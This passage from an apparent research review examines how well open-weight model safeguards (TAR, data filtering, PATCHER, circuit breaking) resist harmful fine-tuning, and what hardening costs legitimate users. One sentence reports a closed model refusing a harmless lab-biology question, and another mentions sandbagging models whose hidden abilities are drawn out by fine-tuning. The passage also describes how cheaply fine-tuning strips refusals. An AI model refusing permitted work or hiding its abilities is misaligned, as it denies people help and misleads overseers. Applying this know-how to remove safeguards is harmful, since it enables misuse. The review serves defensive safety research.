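TamperBench covers only refusal safeguards, so it can't show how well filtering or unlearning resists tampering. Most of the models it tests are also small by current standards. Hossain and colleagues ran a few tests on models with 32 and 70 billion parameters and found them no harder to tamper with. One attack raised the StrongREJECT score of Llama-3-70B-Instruct to 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. StrongREJECT rates how convincing an answer is, not whether its instructions would work.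 A high score shows that the safeguard is gone, but an 8-billion-parameter model without safeguards may still have too little knowledge to be dangerous.

### Thousands of steps, or hundreds?

Researchers often describe a defence by how much harmful fine-tuning it survives, and the developers of a defence tend to report more than other people find. According to Casper and colleagues, research on new defences often reports resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful training examples, while the best defences last only several hundred steps when a second team attacks them. These units don't match, because one step usually processes a batch of examples. At 32 examples per step, 300 steps would use 9,600 examples, so part of the gap may be a matter of counting. (Hossain and colleagues, who cite an earlier version of the same review, give both figures in steps.)

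In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove TAR's safeguards even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning. In the published version, they changed "thousands" to "hundreds".

Outsiders probably break defences sooner partly because each defence trains against a narrow range of attacks. TAR, for example, trains a model to resist a particular kind of fine-tuning, but a real attacker can try something else. Casper and colleagues suggest that training against more varied attacks might produce resistance that carries over better, but they also think there may be limits to how deeply any method can remove knowledge once a model has it.

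Step counts are also a poor measure of the time and money an attack takes. Casper and colleagues point out that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. When a safeguard on a small model lasts several hundred steps, the computing needed to remove it is nearly free. Most of the attacker's effort goes into finding suitable text and learning how to run the training.

### How long does filtering last?

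O'Brien and colleagues report that their filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. That is more than ten times as much as the defences they applied after pretraining could withstand.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) use running times from O'Brien and colleagues to estimate that one such attack takes close to ten hours on an H200, a high-end AI chip, and costs about $50. The estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset and knows how to fine-tune a language model, but some attackers would lack the data or the skill.

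#### The protein-model study

Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), also ran their own durability test on protein language models. These models learn from sequences of amino acids instead of words, by predicting hidden amino acids. Biologists use them to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. The same ability might help someone design a more dangerous virus, and developers typically release these models with open weights.

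The researchers trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on about 315 billion tokens each. They trained some on the full dataset and others on data with viral proteins removed. The filters ranged from narrow (only viruses that infect humans) to broad (all viruses, plus similar proteins from other organisms).

The filters made the models worse at viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins, and the effect grew with model size. In a test of predicting the effects of mutations, scaling up from 8 million to 3 billion parameters helped a filtered model 99% as much as an unfiltered one on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral ones.

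Fine-tuning on the missing proteins then restored almost all of the lost performance. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. Models of every size needed no more than 1.4 billion tokens, less than half a percent of the number used in pretraining.

Larger models took more computation to restore, with the 3-billion-parameter model needing roughly three to six times as much as the 650-million-parameter one. If the cost kept rising in proportion to size, restoring a model with 300 billion parameters would cost about $8,000. That estimate extrapolates far beyond the models the researchers tested. Even if it is right, $8,000 might stop a hobbyist but would not stop an organised group.

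These prices exclude the work of finding the data, which is easy for proteins because most sequences are public but may be much harder in other subjects. The study also offers some evidence that restricting data could help. When the researchers filtered out only some viral families, the models did worse on those families but not on the rest, so the models had not simply picked up the missing knowledge from related viruses. If laboratories restricted access to the sequences of the most dangerous families, an attacker would have to obtain them before fine-tuning a model on them.

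Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and their tests measure skill with viral proteins, which falls well short of an ability to cause harm. Even so, the study weakens a common argument for release. According to AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026), developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights. Filtering alone doesn't justify publishing the weights of models this small.

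#### Can removing information guarantee resistance?

The one-parameter model from the previous section can relearn even faster than it did there. At the filtered model's starting point, θ = 0, the gradient of the loss ½(θ − 1)² is −1, so a single training step with a learning rate of 1 takes θ exactly to the dangerous answer, 1, even though the model held no information about that answer. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues use a similar example to prove that the amount of information in a released model can't, on its own, guarantee a minimum relearning time. Such a guarantee would also need assumptions about how quickly an attacker's training can progress.

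Rosati, Carbo and colleagues' experiments on O'Brien and colleagues' models are less decisive than their proof. They fine-tuned the models for 293 steps on biology questions from WMDP. The filtered model, as released, reached 58.5% on the questions it was trained on, and the unfiltered model reached 68.9%. When they stored the filtered model's weights differently, without changing its answers, it reached 69.3%. They conclude that the resistance in the original study was an artifact of how the weights were stored.

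However, a model can do well on its training questions by memorising them, so questions it has not seen are a better test of relearning. On unseen questions, the filtered model scored 45.3% as released and 54.0% when stored differently, while the unfiltered model scored 60.0%. Storing the filtered model differently therefore closed a little over half the gap. With only three runs of each kind, the remaining six points may be noise or may reflect knowledge the filtered model still lacked. The runs were also much shorter than the 10,000 steps O'Brien and colleagues tested. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues accept in their discussion that filtering can slow an attack.

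Filtering has other weaknesses that greater durability would not fix. According to Casper and colleagues, it seems to work best for whole fields of science and poorly for simpler tendencies such as toxicity. It is still unclear whether filtering could separate offensive hacking from defensive security, because the two draw on so much of the same knowledge. Filtering can also be incomplete from the start. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which filtering removed about a third of a model's above-chance performance on a test of weapons-related knowledge. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tried, alone or together, held up when an attacker both fine-tuned the model and gave it the missing information in context.

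### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. If ten equally capable models are available without hardening, hardening an eleventh prevents very little, because misusers will download one of the ten.

For most purposes, there are plenty of alternatives to a model that is hard to retrain. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes open-weight models as rapidly catching up with closed ones and already seeming to match or surpass them in some areas. In *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher blogging at bede.im gave several models a harmless question about preparing clinical samples, and a molecular biologist graded the answers. Two open-weight models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 85%. Claude Opus 5, a closed model, scored 75%, and Claude Opus 5.5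 refused to answer. The test had only one question, which did not touch on weapons, and one grader, but it suggests that anyone who wants help with ordinary laboratory biology can choose among several open models.

People who want to misuse AI may not need an open-weight model. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorist use of the internet, tested 27 leading models on almost 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist activity. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026), a news item from a German crime-prevention body, reports that about a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help. Open models stripped of their safeguards complied with almost every request. Someone who couldn't get help from a hardened model could try another one, repeatedly if necessary.

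A developer also can't count on rivals to harden their models. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) finds that safety practices differ significantly across developers and countries, and that there is no shared standard for when or how to release an advanced model openly.

Hardening could prevent the most misuse when a model can do something dangerous that no other available model can. That is most likely at the frontier, where misuse could also do more harm. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) cites evidence that the gap in dangerous capabilities between a model with and without its safeguards grows with scale. But there is very little evidence about how well hardening holds up in frontier models. The studies above mostly tested models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the largest open-weight models have more than a trillion. Casper and colleagues know of only one frontier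 open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported testing it against harmful fine-tuning before release.

### A formula for the benefit

The considerations so far fit into a simple product:

benefit = N × d × a × H

- N is the number of people who would misuse this model if it were easy to retrain.
- d is the share of them whom the added cost deters.
- a is the share of those deterred who have no equally capable unhardened alternative.
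- H is the average harm per case.

Risk analysts already break down other AI harms in much the same way. Aguirre, Gershovich and colleagues (2025), for example, built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. Each model estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely they are to succeed and how much damage they do.

The numbers in the table are invented to show how the formula works. They describe a year of fraud committed using a capable open-weight model that its developer has hardened against retraining.

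| | A comparable unhardened model is available | No comparable model is available |
|---|---|---|
| Would-be misusers (N) | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share deterred (d) | 40% | 40% |
| Share of those with no alternative (a) | 5% | 90% |
| Cases prevented | 20 | 360 |
| Harm per case (H) | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm prevented | $1 million | $18 million |

The hardening is equally strong in both columns, but the benefit is eighteen times larger in the second. Raising the share deterred from 40% to 80% would double the benefit in either case, but whether a rival had released a similar model would matter much more.

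The situation in the second column is also temporary. If a rival released an equally capable unhardened model after six months, hardening would prevent 180 cases in the first half of the year and 10 in the second. Hardening a frontier model mostly delays misuse, and the length of the delay depends on how soon other developers catch up.

Rare disasters can produce the same totals as fraud. Suppose that ten groups a year would try to use the model for a mass attack, that each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 billion of damage, and that hardening deters 20% of them. The expected harm per group is $10 million. If 90% of the deterred groups have no alternative, the benefit is 10 × 0.2 × 0.9 × $10 million, or $18 million. If a comparable model is available, the benefit falls to $1 million. But these estimates depend almost entirely on the one-in-a-thousand figure, which nobody has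 the data to check. If the true chance were one in ten thousand, the benefit would be a tenth as large.

The formula doesn't apply to accidental damage to safeguards. An insurer that unintentionally weakens a model's refusals won't switch to another model to avoid them, so a safeguard that survived ordinary fine-tuning would help that insurer no matter how many unhardened models were available.

### Can a weak safeguard still deter people?

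One argument for partial resistance is that most misusers are not machine-learning experts. A safeguard that a specialist can remove in an afternoon may be enough to stop someone who has never trained a model. Terrorists have historically preferred cheap, accessible, reliable and adaptable technologies to highly sophisticated ones, according to *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, an article from CTC, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, similarly predicts that extremists will use AI opportunistically as it becomes part of everyday software. Such people might give up after a failed attempt at fine-tuning, or never try it. They could make up a large share of would-be misusers, even if an attack costs only $80.

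Unskilled people might also just move to an easier tool. Their preference for cheap, accessible technology makes them easy to deter and quick to switch, so a high value of d may come with a low value of a. Stephen Casper made a related prediction in an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* He expects the first very large AI-enabled terrorist attack to involve either an open-weight model or a poorly safeguarded closed one. He and his co-authors define a major attack as one that kills or badly hurts more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. If poorly safeguarded closed models are a realistic route to such an attack, hardening open models leaves that route available.

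A more serious objection is that only one person has to remove an open-weight model's safeguards. That person can publish the altered copy, and unskilled misusers then need only download it. People have already disabled the safeguards in thousands of open-weight models, which shows that many are willing to do this. Film and music companies had much the same problem with copy protection.

As a rough calculation, suppose that 100 people in the world have the skill to undo a safeguard, and that each has a 5% chance of doing so and publishing the altered model within a year. If they act independently, the chance that nobody publishes one is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. On average, the first altered copy would appear after about ten weeks. Hardening would then prevent roughly 70 of the 360 cases in the second column of the table during the first year, and almost none after that. If each person's chance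 were 1%, the first copy would appear after about a year on average, and hardening would prevent around 230 cases in the first year.

This calculation is somewhat too pessimistic because it assumes that everyone who wants to misuse the model finds the altered copy on the day it appears and can run it. Large models need expensive hardware, and a copy from a stranger may be broken or contain malicious code. Some kinds of hardening may also leave the altered copy worse than the original. Maiwald and colleagues found that their protein models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins as they recovered their performance on viral ones. Hosting sites can also take altered copies down, although Casper and colleagues note that platforms such as Hugging Face can struggle to identify models that break their rules.

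## Can a hard-to-retrain model still be adapted to ordinary work?

Hardened models can probably still learn work unrelated to the restricted subject. Some start out much worse at it, though, and few experiments have compared a hardened model with an unhardened one given the same training. How much ability a model loses depends mostly on the hardening method. TAR weakens a model's general abilities, while pretraining data filtering seems to do little harm outside the filtered field. There is almost no evidence on how hardening affects people who work close to a restricted subject, such as virologists, because the usual tests don't cover their subjects.

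### What TAR costs before anyone fine-tunes

Tamirisa and colleagues reported in a 2024 preprint that making Llama-3-8B-Instruct hard to retrain on biosecurity knowledge lowered its general accuracy from 67.3% to 54.9%. They measured this on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, leaving out the subjects related to biosecurity, so the model had become worse at subjects they did not mean to restrict, such as law and history. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's margin over chance fell from 42.3 points to 29.9, a loss of 29%.

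The same model lost only 1.5 to 2.3 points with unlearning methods that had no tamper resistance, but attacks restored most of the hazardous knowledge. TAR's developer can choose a point in between by changing the weight on tamper resistance relative to keeping the model's abilities. The table gives the biosecurity results from the preprint and from the version published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Hazardous accuracy is the average WMDP biology score after an attack, so lower is better for the defender.

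| | General accuracy, preprint | General accuracy, published | Hazardous accuracy, preprint | Hazardous accuracy, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 67.3 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| TAR's first phase only | 59.7 | 59.7 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| TAR, weight 1 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 40.8 | 39.9 |
| TAR, weight 4 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 31.3 | 35.2 |

At a weight of 1, the second phase lowers hazardous accuracy by about 20 points and raises general accuracy by 2.8 points, presumably because it keeps training the model on harmless text. In the preprint, raising the weight from 1 to 4 lowered general accuracy by 7.6 points and hazardous accuracy by a further 9.5, or 0.8 points of general accuracy lost for each point of hazardous accuracy removed. In the published version, the drops were 7.8 and 4.7 points, which raises that ratio to about 1.7. (The published caption still gives the drop in hazardous accuracy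 as nearly 10 points, which matches the preprint's numbers but not the published ones.) A developer who cared about downstream users would have good reason to keep the weight at 1.

#### What the correction changed

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) announced on *tamper-resistance*, the code page for TAR, on 14 October 2024 that they had found a data contamination problem and trained a new biosecurity model. The first one had been public since 7 August. Tamirisa and colleagues explain in the published version that one of the datasets of harmless text TAR uses to preserve a model's abilities contained a significant amount of the material TAR is supposed to suppress, so part of the training was teaching the model what another part was meant to suppress.

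They also found a fault in the software that shuffles training data, which had made their test attacks too similar to the simulated attacks used in hardening. After the fault was fixed, TAR's resistance to 1,000-step attacks varied from run to run. The published tests use 500-step attacks, whereas most attacks in the preprint ran for 1,000 steps.

These corrections made TAR look weaker but barely changed its average loss of general accuracy, which went from 11.7 to 10.6 percentage points across the three fields. The biosecurity model's accuracy on hazardous questions after an attack rose from 31.3% to 35.2%, even though the attacks were shorter. The loss of general accuracy stayed at about 12.5 points for biosecurity, grew from 10.3 to 11.7 for chemistry and shrank from 12.4 to 7.5 for cybersecurity.

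TAR's refusal version also performs worse than the original model. On MT-Bench, a test of conversation that a language model grades out of ten, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 8.1 and the hardened model scored 6.3 after 100 extra steps of ordinary training to restore some of its abilities. Tamirisa and colleagues say that benign capabilities are "largely preserved", since 6.3 beats some fairly capable open models, but they leave study of the full effect to future work. Jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a refusal) also succeeded more often on the hardened model before anyone had tampered with it, at 31.4% compared with 14.7% for the original. Someone who only wanted to run the model as released would be better off with the original.

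### What other defences cost

TAR's losses look larger on a harder test. Hossain and colleagues gave the released TAR model 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, and it scored about 18%, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Of the 27 percentage points lost, 8 came from answers in the wrong format and 19 from wrong answers.

The formatting errors matter less to someone who plans to fine-tune. An insurer's training examples would show the model how to format an answer, and it would probably learn that quickly. But even with those eight points restored, the model would score only 0.26 on MMLU-Pro. Most MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so guessing scores a little over 0.1, and the model would still have lost more than half of its advantage over chance. The same calculation gave 29% on MMLU. If harder questions expose more of the damage, MMLU understates what a company with demanding work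 would lose.

MMLU-Pro also seems to be a fair guide to other abilities. Hossain and colleagues found that when tampering lowered a model's MMLU-Pro score by at least 10%, its scores for following instructions, conversation, mathematics and coding each fell by at least 10% in 79% to 89% of cases. These models were damaged by attacks, so the pattern may differ somewhat for models damaged by a defence.

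CRL, the extension of circuit breaking, left MMLU-Pro at about 0.45, so its users lose almost nothing, but it gives them almost no protection against deliberate attacks. Two other defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, greatly reduced capability and still protected little. When Hossain and colleagues applied them to Llama models, MMLU-Pro scores fell from between 0.38 and 0.46 to between 0.07 and 0.09, while average harmfulness after malicious attacks stayed at 0.70 or above. MMLU-Pro scores that low are worse than guessing, which suggests that the models often failed to give a usable answer.

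Some of this damage comes from poorly chosen settings. Hossain and colleagues searched for better settings for two defences, Booster and a reimplementation of TAR, on three models. In five of the six cases, the tuned defence did less damage than the default one. With tuning, the drop in MMLU-Pro score caused by Booster on Llama-3-8B-Instruct shrank from 14 points to 8, and the drop caused by the TAR variant on the base version of Llama-3-8B shrank from 13 points to 7. They chose the settings that best resisted a weak attack, without considering general ability, so selecting for both might reduce the damage further. Even then, the defences would still stop only weak attacks.

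### Teaching a hardened model economics

Tamirisa and colleagues also tested directly whether TAR models can learn harmless material. They fine-tuned hardened models on economics text, then gave them MMLU's high-school macroeconomics and microeconomics questions.

| Hardened against | Version | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | Preprint | 56.7 | 64.2 | 7.5 |
| Cybersecurity | Preprint | 56.8 | 62.2 | 5.4 |
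| Biosecurity | Published | 59.7 | 64.7 | 5.0 |
| Chemistry | Published | 58.6 | 62.8 | 4.2 |

The safeguards survived training on economics. In the published version, the biosecurity model's score on hazardous questions rose from 28.1% to 30.1%, and the chemistry model's fell slightly. So a model trained with TAR can still learn economics, and doing so does not bring the hazardous knowledge back.

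Neither version of the table includes an undefended model trained on the same text, which makes the gains hard to interpret. Let A₀ and A₁ be the undefended model's scores before and after fine-tuning, and H₀ and H₁ the hardened model's. What hardening costs the user is

A₁ − H₁ = (A₀ − H₀) + [(A₁ − A₀) − (H₁ − H₀)]

The first bracket is the ability lost before release. The second is the difference in how much the two models gain from the same training. Tamirisa and colleagues report H₀ and H₁ but neither value of A.

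The preprint's biosecurity model went from 56.7 to 64.2. Suppose, to use invented figures, that the undefended model would have gone from 66 to 70. The hardened model would then finish 5.8 points behind, and below where the undefended model started, despite gaining 7.5 points against the undefended model's 4. The larger gain makes the hardened model look easier to teach, but some of that gain would be recovery of economics that it knew before hardening.

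The published numbers fit that explanation. The corrected biosecurity model began 3 points above the original and finished only half a point above it, as though both were recovering towards the same level. The two runs used different batch sizes and possibly different amounts of training, so this is only weak evidence.

The training settings also matter because TAR interferes with training more at some settings than at others. The economics runs used a learning rate no more than a tenth of the one in most of the attacks. Success at one cautious setting is more encouraging for an insurer who copies it than for one who uses the software's default settings.

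### Tests with a comparison model

Rosati, Wehner and colleagues included an undefended model in their tests of representation noising, but the tasks they used were very different from the harmful text.

*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the 2026 paper that introduced PATCHER, provides a more recent comparison. Its main experiments used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. The control was the same model with ordinary refusal training, a sensible choice because nearly every chat model has it. In the standard run, each model trained for 2,000 steps on 800 school-level math word problems and 200 harmful requests with compliant answers. Afterwards, the PATCHER model did about as well at mathematics as the control, and this held for datasets of different sizes.

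Its mathematics score also stayed stable across a wide range of settings for how strongly the defence counters a simulated attack. At the most extreme setting, hardening sometimes made the model write incoherent text, so the paper uses the midpoint of the range.

A fifth of the training data was harmful, so this test was an attack that included mathematics training. The paper includes the mathematics to check that the defence leaves the model useful, but an honest company would not normally train on compliant answers to harmful requests. The result does suggest that a few bad examples in a company's data need not ruin a PATCHER model. This is less likely to be true of TAR models, which lose general ability when they resist an attack.

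### What filtering removes

O'Brien and colleagues have the best evidence about capability losses before fine-tuning, because they trained an unfiltered model of the same size on the same number of tokens for comparison. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on 53 MMLU subjects outside biology, on three tests of everyday reasoning and reading, and even on high-school and college biology.

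These were weak models, however. O'Brien and colleagues stopped training once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP's biology questions, and none of their models is competitive with the best models of its size. Filtering can't remove much advanced biology from a model that would have learned little of it anyway, so filtering the data for a stronger model might cause losses that this comparison could not have detected.

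The researchers also fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles. The filtered models' hazardous knowledge did not increase, whereas circuit breaking quickly stopped working. This is encouraging for a company that wants to adapt a model without weakening its safeguards, but the test measured only hazardous knowledge, not how well the models learned from the articles. A filtered model should learn to handle insurance claims as quickly as an unfiltered one, but the study did not test this.

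#### Harmless documents

The strong filter removed about one document in twelve from the data used in the main part of training, and very few of those documents can have been about biological weapons. Its list of suspicious terms included "pathogen", and O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little.

O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter was almost as blunt, because it used the classifier only in the final part of training. There, the classifier cleared nearly half of the flagged documents. If the same proportion of flagged documents was harmless in the main part, the filter removed about 4% of all the documents in that part for no safety benefit. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the final part contained more specialised text. To keep the amount of science steady, they also filled the gaps in the final part with flagged documents that the classifier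 had cleared, which may have helped the weak-filter model retain its knowledge of biology.

A developer could keep most of those documents at modest cost. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 H100 chips, or 2,880 chip-hours. It would cost about $11,000 at the price implied by Maiwald and colleagues' figures, just under $4 per chip-hour, which is little compared with the cost of training a large model. O'Brien and colleagues regard better classification as a solvable engineering problem, but they acknowledge that removing so much text may change a model in ways that standard tests miss.

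### Virology, toxicology and defensive security

Selectivity is hardest to achieve in fields close to the restricted ones, and those fields have been measured least. O'Brien and colleagues left virology and medical genetics out of both of their MMLU groups because those questions overlap with WMDP. Tamirisa and colleagues dropped the subjects related to each restricted field before calculating general accuracy. These exclusions make sense for detecting unintended damage, but they mean a virologist can't learn from either study how much virology the model has left.

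Some of the loss is intended, because safeguards target knowledge that legitimate researchers also use. WMDP has a category on viral vectors, which are modified viruses that carry genes into cells. One of its questions asks which vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells, something a gene-therapy laboratory would want a model to know. When a safeguard pushes the WMDP score down to 25%, the developer counts it as a success, but the laboratory loses a useful assistant. Similarly, filtering out viral proteins made Maiwald and colleagues' protein models worse at the same proteins that vaccine developers study.

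#### How broad the restricted subject can be

The material TAR trained against was much broader than biological weapons. For biosecurity, Tamirisa and colleagues used a language model to pick out "Cellular Biology" text from biology-related material. They treated that text as hazardous and added a general set of biology questions and answers. They kept papers closer to real biological threats for testing. In effect, the model learned to resist training on cell biology, and a cancer laboratory could easily run into that resistance when fine-tuning the model on its own papers.

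For cybersecurity, the hazardous text was about 18,000 write-ups from capture-the-flag contests, in which players break into practice systems. Students and professional defenders learn from the same write-ups. A company training a model to explain how intruders got into its network would use data much like the data TAR is designed to block.

A toxicologist at a poison-control centre cannot check in advance whether the centre's records overlap with the hazardous chemistry text, because that text is understandably private. The only way to find out is to fine-tune the model and examine the result.

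Tamirisa and colleagues advise keeping restricted material out of the training data, but their own contamination problem suggests that this is difficult. They knew exactly which text they had restricted and still missed it. A hospital could search its notes for suspicious terms such as "pathogen", but that would flag a large part of an infectious-disease ward's records.

#### Giving the model the paper instead

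A virologist using a filtered model can paste the relevant paper into the prompt instead of retraining it. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions written from the abstracts of biology papers. Filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

Models with circuit breaking often could not use the abstract, even though it contained the answer. This is good for security, and O'Brien and colleagues conclude that filtering and circuit breaking work best together. But the combination is the worst option for the virologist, because filtering removes the model's knowledge of the subject and circuit breaking stops the model from using text about it.

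O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate than models that had seen it. They suspect that a model can pick up rudeness anywhere, whereas precise facts come from few documents. If so, a company that moderates online comments would gain little from a model trained without abusive text, and the model might be worse at recognising abuse.

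### What a small laboratory would pay

Developers pay for the hardening itself, and some methods are expensive. The PATCHER paper gives times and memory for several of them:

| Method | Hours | Total memory (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 1.00 | 35 |
| Booster | 3.32 | 54 |
| TAR | 2.50 | 71 |
| PATCHER | 2.25 | 44 |
| PATCHER, run in parallel | 1.55 | 91 |

Larger models need far more computing power. For an 8-billion-parameter model, Tamirisa and colleagues recommend eight A100 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. The settings search that reduced the damage from Booster and TAR took 40 trials for each attack or defence it tuned, which multiplies the computation needed. O'Brien and colleagues had the resources to train several models from scratch, but left TAR out of their comparison because it was computationally demanding and "delicate". They also cite earlier work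 in which TAR models lost fluency and unrelated abilities.

A small laboratory that downloads a hardened model avoids these costs unless it wants to publish its own version. Suppose a university adapts a hardened model for rural clinics and wants to release the result. If the extra training has weakened the protection, the university must either harden the model again, with hardware it may not have, or release a model that is easier to misuse than the original.

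Failed runs are likely to be the more common expense. If a fraction *p* of the settings a student might try gives a good result, and each attempt is an independent guess, the student needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If half the settings work on an ordinary model, the student needs two attempts. If hardening cut the fraction to one in ten, the student would need ten, and at $20 a run the project would cost $200 instead of $40. The student might give up after the third failure without knowing whether the problem was the data, the settings or the model.

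None of these studies reports *p*, because they search much harder for settings that work for an attacker than for ones that work for an honest user. TamperBench tries 40 combinations of settings for each attack, whereas the economics test reports one in each version. This makes sense for finding security flaws, but it gives little evidence of how often an ordinary user would succeed.

### Experiments still to run

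None of the studies above includes the following tests, though other researchers may have run some of them. A developer would need the results before telling users what a hardened model can still learn.

- Fine-tune hardened and unhardened copies on a neighbouring subject, such as plant virology, toxicology or the analysis of computer break-ins, and measure what each copy learns. The existing tests of learning use economics, mathematics and the rewriting of structured data.
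- Add restricted text to harmless training data in increasing amounts, from one document in a thousand to one in ten, and find the point at which a TAR model's performance collapses. Without that number, the advice to avoid contaminated data is hard to follow.
- Teach a hardened model a new language. This takes far more training than the economics test and moves the weights further from the values the developer protected.
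- Attack a hardened model after someone has fine-tuned it for honest work. Tamirisa and colleagues checked that hazardous knowledge was still missing after the economics training, but not whether it had become easier to restore.
- Measure how quickly filtered models learn ordinary tasks compared with unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues have released both kinds, so this needs no new pretraining.
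- Repeat any of these on a model near the frontier. The tests of benign fine-tuning above all use models with 8 billion parameters or fewer.

Most of this would be cheap. Testing two copies of a model on four subjects, with ten combinations of settings and three repeats of each, would take 240 runs. If each run took two hours on one H100 at $4 an hour, the computing would cost $1,920. TamperBench already fine-tunes models on harmless data to test whether they still refuse harmful requests, so adding a score for how well they learned the task would partly answer the question.

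## What happens to interpretability and safety research?

Hardening should do little harm to research that only reads a model's activations, unless the hardening method works by scrambling them. It could do more harm to research that retrains models. The most serious harm is to outside safety testers, who often retrain a model to find out what it can do. If retraining a hardened model doesn't bring out a dangerous ability, they can't easily tell whether the model lacks that ability or the hardening is keeping it hidden.

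### Which research changes the model?

Much interpretability research doesn't change the model's weights. Researchers run text through the model, record its activations and look for patterns, sometimes by training a probe or a sparse autoencoder on the recordings. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, only a few of them active at a time. Training either tool leaves the original model unchanged. Goodfire, an interpretability company, trained sparse autoencoders on DeepSeek R1, and Casper and colleagues cite this work as an example of the safety research that R1's open release made possible.

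Researchers can test what a pattern of activations does by adding it (steering) or removing it (ablation) while the model runs and observing how its answers change. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found features linked to refusal in two open chat models, then altered those features to confirm that they affected whether the models refused. The features also helped probes recognise unfamiliar kinds of adversarial prompt.

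Other research depends on retraining models. Some researchers train a known flaw into a model, such as a habit of hiding what it can do, then check whether detection methods find it. They call these models "model organisms", after the mice and fruit flies used in biology. Others fine-tune a model to draw out abilities it doesn't normally show. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes fine-tuning as the most widely adopted way to recover a hidden capability, and one that needs only a few correct examples.

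### Reading a hardened model

Spectral methods such as SpecDef should still let researchers do most reading and steering of a model's activations, because they preserve the function the model computes. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues multiplied singular values of the model's weight matrices by up to a billion, and its scores on five standard tests changed by no more than one percentage point. Probes and sparse autoencoders have their own weights, so these methods don't slow their training.

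There are two likely exceptions. A student who wants to study a large model on one graphics card would usually quantize it first, and quantization ruins a spectrally deformed model. Influence functions, which estimate which training documents shaped an answer, could also work less well. They use the gradients and curvature of the loss, and practical versions rely on approximations that would probably be less accurate when the curvature is extreme.

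Researchers can still read the activations of a model trained with TAR, but the model has lost much of its general ability. A finding about how it does arithmetic may not apply to a model whose abilities are intact.

Interpretability researchers usually want to learn about language models in general, so it matters whether a hardened model still resembles the others. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared an ordinary Llama 2 chat model with a version that had undergone latent adversarial training, which O'Brien and colleagues combined with circuit breaking. The researchers measured how activations differed between 100 harmful and 100 harmless instructions. In the ordinary model, one direction accounted for 49% of the variation in those differences and the next for 5%. After latent adversarial training, the figures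 were 54% and 20%. Someone who studied only the hardened version might conclude that refusal depends on two main directions, when in the ordinary model it is closer to one.

However, edits to activations still worked after latent adversarial training, which is reassuring for researchers who test explanations this way. When Abbas and colleagues suppressed each model's own refusal pattern, the hardened model refused 17% of 520 test requests and the ordinary one refused 20%, a difference that could be chance. The edit also worked best at the same layer in both models. But these results come from one small model from 2023, and other methods may behave differently.

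More is known about unlearned models. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations on a question about a subject with its activations on the same question without the identifying details. If the model knows the subject, the difference should point in a similar direction across questions. In ten models, the differences pointed in similar directions for questions about Harry Potter and scattered for questions about authors whom other researchers had invented.

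Peleg and colleagues then applied five unlearning methods to three models. Their measurements could distinguish methods that mainly change a model's outputs from one that distorts its activations, even when the outputs looked equally good. When activations were more scattered, knowledge also tended to be harder to recover by putting examples in the prompt. The correlation was about 0.5, so scattering accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in how the models ranked. For some other attacks, the correlation was reversed.

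Measurements like these could mislead on a model whose developer had deliberately scrambled its activations. Some unlearning methods push activations on the unwanted subject towards a random direction, much as TAR's first phase does, and scattered activations are supposed to be a sign that a model lacks knowledge of a subject. A model treated this way might therefore appear to lack knowledge that an attacker could still recover.

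Sparse autoencoders may give a more detailed picture. *Sparse-Autoencoder-Guided Internal Representation Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) used them to look for features that mark a subject as familiar or unfamiliar. Unlearning methods that only raise the model's error on unwanted text weakened the "familiar" features but didn't strengthen the "unfamiliar" ones, which suggests that the models still represented the subject as familiar.

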